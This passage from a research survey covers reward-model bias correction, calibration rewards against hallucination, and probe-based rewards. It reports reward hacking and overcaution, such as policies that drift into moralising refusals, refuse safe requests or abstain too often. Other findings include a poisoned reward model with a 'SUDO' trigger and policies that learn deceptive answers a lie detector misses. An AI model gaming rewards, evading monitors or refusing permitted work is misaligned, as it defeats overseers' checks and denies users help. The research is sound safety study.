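- The researchers append a warning that the answer may be harmful or misleading to the better answer, and a claim that it is helpful and safe to the worse one.
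- They insert a trigger word, "SUDO", before the answer of a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

Small classifiers then predict whether each pair is altered or original. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF answers scored by Skywork-Llama-8B, a classifier using the ordinary activations was right 50.9% of the time, while one using the sparse features was right 94.6% of the time. This may overstate how well the features reveal instability, because the classifier could partly be detecting GPT-4o's style.

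The paper proposes two corrections. Feature steering finds the features that become more active after the change and switches them off or reverses them. Residual correction keeps the reward model's original score and adds a weighted sum of all the sparse features to it. The weights are trained to restore the right order on altered pairs while keeping the sum close to zero on ordinary ones.

The table shows the percentage of the reversed preferences that each method restored for Skywork-Llama-8B. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, so the TruthfulQA pairs test whether the reward model prefers a true answer to a false one.

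| Dataset | Change | Steering on ordinary activations | Steering on sparse features | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paraphrase | 8.0 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| | Added phrases | 10.3 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Paraphrase | 5.2 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| | Added phrases | 10.3 | 17.9 | 92.3 |

Residual correction did little harm to Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy elsewhere. The model still ranked 94% to 100% of the ordinary pairs correctly, and its RewardBench 2 score stayed close to the original 87.0%. Steering on sparse features reduced that score to about 81%. But for the trigger word, steering restored about 95% of preferences on both datasets, while residual correction restored 21% on HH-RLHF and 92% on TruthfulQA.

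Across the four reward models, residual correction restored 81% to 100% of preferences after added phrases but only 21% to 82% after paraphrases. An added phrase changes every answer in much the same way, whereas each paraphrase changes different words. Some paraphrases may also have changed more than the wording. In one of the paper's examples, a sympathetic remark about using alcohol to calm down became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which is arguably worse to say to someone who is struggling.

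These results fit Fein and colleagues' division, since both papers find that a fault with a consistent trace is easier to remove. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar success from suppressing sparse features linked to formatting in six reward models. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes tests of style bias. Residual correction might handle agreement better than a single direction because it learns from examples of the correct ranking and can combine many features, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does not include that test.

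### From an edited reward model to a policy

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on their corrected reward models, and the ETH Zurich researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work. Fein and colleagues tested the length correction with best-of-N, choosing among 64 answers. For four of the models, the corrected version's choices won 51% to 54% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original's, but for AllenAI's they won only 46%. Fein and colleagues did not run this test on the corrections for hedging or stated confidence, which are the two most relevant to hallucination.

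In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later paper by an overlapping team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain that benchmark results are not enough because removing one bias can push a policy towards another that the reward model still rewards. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Shorter answers have less room for hedges, and reward models tend to favour answers without hedges.

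This experiment used a plain length penalty, so it doesn't show that projection would have the same side effect. Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or removes something useful. Their proof constructs four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the policy's starting point, but lead to different outcomes. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

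Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, come closer to such a test with a related method. They edit the scoring weights w along a direction C for each attribute:

w_new = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C.

If C is Fein and colleagues' direction and λ is 1, this correction is the same as full projection. Liu and colleagues instead find C from how activations vary with a learned measure of the attribute, and choose λ so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls only slightly. For each new dataset, they select the edits that matter most, which may include edits for length, confidence or sycophancy.

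They trained two small policies with GRPO using RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, once with its original weights and once with several edits combined. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the policies' answers.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
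| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Both policies became more sycophantic with the original reward and less so with the edited one, without a loss in judged quality. So editing a reward model's last layer can improve the policy trained on it, at least for small policies and one reward model. But the sycophancy scores were low throughout, and shorter answers may simply contain less flattery. Liu and colleagues' main results also do not show whether the policies still accepted correct suggestions from users, the behavior that Fein and colleagues' correction damaged most.

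## Rewarding calibrated confidence to reduce hallucination

Removing the direction for hedging stopped reward models from penalising doubt indiscriminately, but it left them with only a weak preference for doubt where it was warranted. Several research groups have instead changed the scoring rule so that a policy gets the highest reward when the confidence it expresses matches how likely it is to be correct.

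### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores more on average than "I don't know", which always scores 0. Training a policy on such scores therefore rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, however unsure the policy is.

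Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence target that the instructions state openly. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Value of a 60% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
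| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is evidently a misprint.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers with a rubric, and they suspect that this rubric may also score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

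The same arithmetic applies to the weights in a rubric. Suppose a rubric has an essential item for giving the correct date and a pitfall item for avoiding false claims, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0 and 0.9. A correct date scores 1.9, "I don't know" scores 0.9 and a wrong date scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. A developer who wants the policy to answer only when it is at least 75% sure has to raise the pitfall weight to 3.

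Kalai and colleagues proposed this for benchmarks and did not train a model on it. They trace hallucination partly to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Penalizing wrong answers can make "I don't know" a better reply than a guess, though it can't teach the model the missing dates.

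### Teaching a reward model about stated confidence

In RLHF, the reward model grades the answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects these grades by appending a confidence score out of 10 to answers from RewardBench. When two answers differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident one, whether or not the answer was good. Leng and colleagues developed two corrections for this bias.

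The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers take an ordinary labelled pair and make four versions of it, with high and low confidence attached to both the chosen and the rejected answer. They then fine-tune the reward model on the loss

−log sigmoid(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

Each term compares a counterfactual pair, which consists of two versions of the same answer that differ only in stated confidence. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

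The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the rest of the answer to get r, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards, m:

new reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5).

If m is 1, an answer with an r of 2 earns 2.8 when the policy states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. An answer with an r of 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

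Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect. The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: error | Accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA: error | Accuracy (%) |
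|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 71.8 | 0.46 | 41.1 |
| PPO with the original reward model, same prompts | 0.22 | 77.5 | 0.55 | 44.1 |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 77.1 | 0.40 | 47.0 |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 77.0 | 0.35 | 44.6 |

Both methods reduced the error with little or no loss of accuracy. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

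But a policy can lower its calibration error just by sounding less confident about everything. To guard against this, a second measure gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. On TruthfulQA, it was 58% for PPO-M and 49% for PPO-C. The PPO-C policy therefore became less overconfident on those questions but no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

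The PPO-C formula may be part of the cause. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy gets the most reward by claiming 100% confidence when it expects an above-average answer and 0% when it expects a below-average one, even if it is actually 70% sure.

### A separate reward for "I don't know"

Developers who have reference answers can reward correctness directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a policy +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with the confidence threshold t set to 0.5.

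Training uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question: two correct, five wrong and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.375, so the abstention, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely. In general, training encourages abstention on a question when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A two-valued reward gives −1 to both abstentions and errors, so an abstention never scores better than a wrong answer.

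Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. A larger language model compared each answer with the reference answer. The table gives percentages for Llama, first on CRAG with retrieved web pages in the prompt, then averaged over all four sets without retrieved documents.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
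|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with documents | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Four sets, no documents | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

As Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, the two-valued reward eliminated abstention and, without documents, made wrong answers more common than before training. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both tests. Error rates were similar when two other language models graded the CRAG answers, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

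### Abstaining too often

A policy can avoid every error by refusing every question, and the policies trained with TruthRL refuse many. When given no documents, Llama declined almost half of the questions and Qwen more than two-thirds. Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 22.7% before training to 18.6% after.

Most of these refusals seem justified. The Llama policy trained on the three-valued reward gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones than the policy trained on the two-valued reward. If each abstention replaced one guess, only about 12% of those guesses would have been right. This estimate is rough because the two policies were trained separately, but 12% is far below the 50% above which guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

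A developer can also move this threshold by changing a, the reward for abstaining. A guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
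| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. This suggests that about 63% of the guesses the model withheld would have been right, which is between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%. Whether that is too much abstention depends on how harmful an error is. It would be too much for trivia questions, but perhaps not for questions about drug doses.

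Some earlier methods were much more cautious. R-Tuning, for example, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions where every sampled answer was wrong. In Wei and colleagues' test on school mathematics, a model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91.3% of problems, while TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

A policy that learns early in training to decline hard questions may never learn to solve them because it stops attempting them, a further problem that these figures don't capture. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and propose a reward under which the policy always answers and states how likely its answer is to be right.

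### Making honest confidence the best strategy

Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the policy for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

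p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

In the last form, the policy controls only q, which appears only in a penalty for its distance from p, so the best choice is to report confidence honestly, with q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Squaring is essential here because if the penalty were the absolute difference between q and c, a policy that was 60% sure would do best to claim 100%.

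An honest policy earns p², which rises with p, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on the first term of the reward. Without that term, an honest policy would earn −p(1 − p), and a policy could get the maximum reward of 0 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

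Not every proper scoring rule works as the penalty. The logarithmic score, which is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one at stated confidence q, also makes it optimal to report confidence honestly, but it has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a simple guessing game with five options, a policy trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer. On real questions, the policy did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate than one trained with the Brier score.

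*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects RLCR to Kalai and colleagues' rule. Suppose a system shows the policy's answer only if q is at least t, and otherwise abstains. Under their rule, multiplied by 1 − t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The average score over all targets between 0 and 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a policy for every target at once, while TruthRL trains it for only one.

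### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that low confidence would often be justified. The table also gives averages over six question sets they did not train on.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
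|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost about one point of accuracy. When the policy trained only on correctness was prompted to analyse its own uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

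About 38% of RLCR's answers on HotpotQA were still wrong. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated policy will hallucinate if it always answers. A developer can reduce this by withholding answers below a chosen confidence, and can change that cut-off without retraining. How well this works depends on how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy trained only on correctness. This makes the filter useful, but a strict cut-off would also discard many correct answers. The error of 0.21 on the other sets is also large enough to mislead a user who takes the stated confidence literally.

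### Attempts to repeat and improve it

The benefit varies between models. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B. RLCR's calibration error was 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 when only correctness was rewarded. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 compared with 0.36.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to calibrate Qwen3-14B using a reward like RLCR's. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so the result shows that the method doesn't work automatically, but not that it can't work on this model.

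*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a policy in this kind of training learns only from confidence values it already produces. If a policy outputs "92%" on nearly every attempt, training never reinforces "70%", even when that would have earned a higher reward. Models that start with a wider range of stated confidence may therefore be easier to calibrate.

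*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) proposes changing the RLCR reward, which gives 0 to any answer stated with zero confidence, whether it is correct or wrong. The paper argues that this overlap between correct and wrong answers may make learning unstable, so its alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. This objection concerns only how easily a policy learns, because the overlap does not affect the proof that honesty is optimal.

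*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a hybrid reward that, for stated confidence q, gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. Expected reward is still highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and this maximum rises with p. The hybrid therefore punishes overconfidence much as the logarithmic score does, without rewarding deliberate errors. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence that the policy expresses during its reasoning.

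### Answers that are hard to check

TruthRL and RLCR both need to know whether each training answer is correct, and errors in checking change the best strategy. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the judge accepts half of wrong answers as correct, a wrong guess loses only 1 point on average, so guessing beats abstaining above 50% confidence instead of 75%. If the judge accepts three-quarters of them, a wrong guess loses nothing on average, so the policy should always guess.

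An overly strict check can also make the policy abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions. A rule-based check might reject correct answers because their wording differs from the reference. If it rejects more than half of them, and the rewards are +1 and −1, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, even when the policy is certain.

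Longer answers are harder to handle because they can mix true and false claims. A biography might make twenty claims, two of them false, and a reader could not tell which two to doubt from a single confidence score for the whole biography. Kalai and colleagues say their framework could treat any answer containing a falsehood as an error, but that considering the number of errors would be more natural.

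Developers could train on questions that they can check and hope that calibrated confidence carries over to other questions. Some evidence supports this. RLCR improved calibration on question sets not used in its training, and TruthRL, trained on CRAG, reduced wrong answers on school mathematics from 16.3% to 12.7%. But all of these tests used questions with short, definite answers.

Leng and colleagues' methods don't need reference answers, so they can use ordinary conversations. However, their reward models learn how likely an answer is to be preferred, rather than how likely it is to be true. If labellers chose an answer that flattered the user or invented a source, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence. For open-ended text, a developer needs a way to judge individual claims, and one candidate is a probe on the model's activations.

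## Using a model's internal features as a reward for correcting hallucinations

A language model with web search can check the claims in a long answer one at a time, but reinforcement learning would need millions of these checks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had such a model label a large set of claims once, trained probes to predict the labels, and used the probes as the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), where a feature is a concept that a model represents in its activations.

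This reward gets its signal from a probe rather than a rubric. It multiplies the probe's score by the verdicts of a judge that checks whether a response is legible and relevant. Only the judge uses criteria written in plain language. A developer can read and edit those criteria, but to change what the probe rewards, they have to relabel its training data and retrain it.

In a post about its paper *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire suggests some possible reasons why a model would make a false claim that its own activations could reveal. The model may not be sure that the task calls for facts rather than fiction, its earlier training may have rewarded it for confidently making things up, or whatever checks facts inside the model may have little influence on what it writes.

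### Training the probes

Prasad and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, write long, detailed answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 65 checkable claims per answer and looked each one up twice on the web. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of roughly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not, and the rest remained undecided.

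For each unsupported claim, the researchers told Gemma that a grader had flagged it and asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemma maintained the false claim 39% of the time. Only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections succeeded, according to Gemini, while 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right thing.

These labels trained four probes.

| Probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Which stretches of text form a single claim |
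| Classification | The chance that a claim is false |
| Correction | The chance that a correction fixes the error without adding another |
| Retraction | The chance that a retraction withdraws the false part |

On held-out data, the classification probe ranked a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. Prasad and colleagues also checked that the probes were well calibrated, which matters because the training treats their outputs as probabilities.

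### From a flagged claim to a reward

Each round of training has five steps.

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of Gemma, answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. The localisation probe finds the claims, and the classification probe flags those with at least a 70% chance of being false.
3. In a separate context, the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. Each response maintains, retracts or corrects it.
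4. The frozen copy reads the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
5. A reinforcement learning update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The frozen copy also acts as the judge. A response that is vague about what was wrong, or that mentions the grader, gets a reward of 0, and an illegible one gets −0.2. The reward multiplies the scores, so a true but irrelevant correction also gets 0, whereas in Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, a good score on one item can make up for a bad score on another.

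A correction that passes these checks earns the correction probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns

0.65 · (retraction probe's estimate − λ),

with the same limits on the part in brackets. Retractions are easier to get right, so without the factor of 0.65 the policy might retract everything. If λ is zero and the probe gives a retraction a 90% chance of being right, it earns 0.585. A correction then pays better only if its own estimated chance of success is above 58.5%. The discount works much like the reward for abstaining in TruthRL, because it sets how sure the policy should be before it commits itself to an answer.

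The number λ keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. It starts at zero, and each step changes it by 0.2 times the difference between the share of retractions and 0.4. If 60% of responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and retracting becomes slightly less attractive.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new questions. That figure is for the whole system, in which the probes monitor each answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 responses. The system takes the most common action among them, picks the response with the highest probe score, and inserts it into the answer before the policy continues.

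The table follows the average number of false claims per answer, using the counts in the paper.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with responses inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 58% |

A developer who released the trained policy without the monitor would get only a 10% reduction in hallucinations. Even that is somewhat surprising, because the reward scored only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers.

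Another 35 points of the reduction come from placing the responses in context. After a correction, the policy makes fewer false claims later in the answer, perhaps because it no longer builds on the mistake or because the correction makes it more careful. Most of this effect does not require training. Goodfire reports that inserting the original Gemma's responses, which are much worse, still gives a 24.9-point reduction through the same effect.

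The last 13 points come from claims that the policy corrects or retracts. Readers still see the false claim, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and a correction.

In the same setup, with a single response per flagged claim, the paper's counts show hallucinations falling by about 31% with the original Gemma and 57% with the trained policy. Reinforcement learning therefore adds about 26 percentage points, while choosing among 32 responses adds only one or two. Supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data was less effective. It reduced hallucinations by 39% in one run with responses inserted, and did not change the policy's own hallucination rate.

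The probes also worked better than Gemma's own ratings. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model, the chosen responses resolved 34% of the false claims that the monitor had caught. Choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 resolved 22%, and a single response resolved 17%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such ratings hallucinated more than before. The researchers did not repeat that run with the final method, but it suggests that a model's activations can supply a better reward than the same model used as a judge.

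### What happens to the flagged claims

In a random sample in the paper, the monitor catches 56% of the false claims in the final answers, and 85% of the claims it flags are false. Of the false claims the monitor catches, the policy corrects 22%, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%.

| Original claim | The policy's response | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Valiant published a book called *Machine Learning* in 1984 | There is no such book, and he presented his work in research papers | Fixed |
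| The European Commission blocked a Siemens–Alstom rail deal in 2005 (it was 2019) | It is not aware of a blocked deal in 2005 | Correctly retracted |
| Listemann and Codman & Shurtleff were early makers of surgical instruments | Neither was a prominent maker, though the second was a real supplier | Failed fix |
| *Eisner v. Macomber* involved a businessman called Sigmund Eisner | The case does not seem to exist, though it is a well-known Supreme Court case | Incorrectly retracted |

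When the monitor flags a true claim by mistake, the trained policy almost always retracts or changes it, whereas the original Gemma left more than a third of these claims alone. The trained policy probably does this because only corrections and retractions can earn a positive reward. This happens to about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure accounts for it.

The habit could matter more outside this system, because a policy that gives way whenever a grader objects may also give way when a user does, which would make it more sycophantic. The monitor was usually right during training, so its objections were a good reason to reconsider, but a user's objections may be much less reliable. Prasad and colleagues did not test how the trained policy responds to users who challenge it.

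Inserted responses can also derail an answer. In one example, the policy first corrected a detail about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. It later wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting its own statements. About 3% of answers went wrong this way. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more capable model, trained with the responses already in place, would avoid the problem.

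### Side effects and costs

The policy reduced its hallucinations mostly without saying less. Its own answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma. With responses inserted, the average fell to about 59, which explains only a small part of the 45% reduction in hallucinations in that setting.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and the score on the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers without inserted responses, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

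Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps took 128 graphics processors 12.4 hours and cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. They multiplied 9.8 million responses by the price of one search, so the estimate leaves out Gemini's other charges. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a more accurate reward would need fewer steps.

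The $3,818 excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. If each request to Gemini cost as much as one search, the labels cost nearly $60,000. The first training run would then be about six times cheaper rather than ninety, though later runs could reuse the probes.

### One grader for training and testing

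Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools for both. If Gemini tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported because it can't find them on the web, the probes would learn to flag those claims and the policy would learn to retract them. Gemini would then count each retraction as a hallucination removed.

Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini. The size of the 58% reduction therefore depends on a grader whose error rate is unknown. A second grader from another company, or human fact-checks of a sample of final answers, would make the result more convincing.

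### The objection to training against a detector

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not train models against tools that read their internal states. A model could learn to hide a fault from the tool instead of correcting it, so the developer would not get the improvement and could no longer use the tool to notice the fault. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post about an earlier Goodfire essay, calls the approach an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique".

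Prasad and colleagues reply that they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma and required the responses to be natural text. The policy can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes, as with Papadatos and Freedman's probe.

Their results give this reply some support. Gemini judged that a single response resolved 17% of caught false claims before training and 52% after, so higher reward did go with better responses. The monitor caught 62% of false claims in the original Gemma's answers and 61% in the trained policy's, though training never rewarded the policy for evading the monitor. The reward probes are a harder test because training did optimise against them. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 32 responses, the chosen responses resolved about 55% of caught claims, whether the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations or the trained policy's.

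In a later Goodfire paper, Fel and colleagues tested the reply more directly by varying how the probe's score was used in training. In one experiment, a policy could earn reward by opening a file it had been told not to read. In the other, they tried to prevent harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probe detected each behaviour after training. The measure for the forbidden file is balanced accuracy, and the measure for harmful answers is the chance that the probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5 on both.

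| Behaviour | Original accuracy | Training can alter the activations directly | Training can act only through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The probes stayed fairly accurate when training could act only through the text, even if they read the policy's own activations instead of a frozen copy's. So the important precaution seems to be to block the direct route from the probe's score to the activations. Where the original probe failed, a newly fitted one recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, as in Wehner and Fritz's experiment on toxicity.

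A policy can still exploit a frozen probe by finding text that the probe misjudges. Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy's harmfulness score as the main reward for two small models. This cut a standard measure of harmful answers from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the policies also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. In longer runs, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

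The judge in RLFR should catch anything that crude, but not subtler versions. Several corrections Gemini counted as fixed replace an invented detail with a vague, safe statement. In one, the policy replaced an invented 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." with the claim that numerous studies had explored the subject. If a correction is less specific than the original claim, a strict check caps its reward at 0.65, which is still more than any retraction can earn. With more training, the policy might drift towards corrections of this kind. Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps and accept that further optimisation could make evasion easier than honest improvement.

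The outcome may also depend on how well the detector works. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies became honest. Another policy, trained with a detector that caught 57%, learned to write deceptive answers that the detector did not flag. The monitor in RLFR catches a similar share of hallucinations, but the comparison is not exact, because a false claim that it misses earns no reward. The correction and retraction probes matter more, because the policy is rewarded whenever they err in its favour.

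A separate objection would apply even if the probes stayed accurate. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that developers need interpretability tools as a "held-out test set for alignment", an independent check kept out of training. The post itself says it is unknown whether using these tools to train leading models would do more good than harm, and that research is the way to find out. A developer could reserve some probes for testing, but probes for the same concept in the same model may well fail in the same cases.

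### Other uses, including sycophancy

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar reward to systems that answer from retrieved documents. It uses a small frozen critic that reads features of the model's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text. The results suggest that internal signals can help shape a reward in this setting too. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robotics experiment with a different result. Researchers chose a robot's actions using features inside its control model that were associated with success. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features, but the robot did not succeed more often. A feature can predict success without causing it, just as a rubric can predict a reward model's choices without explaining them.

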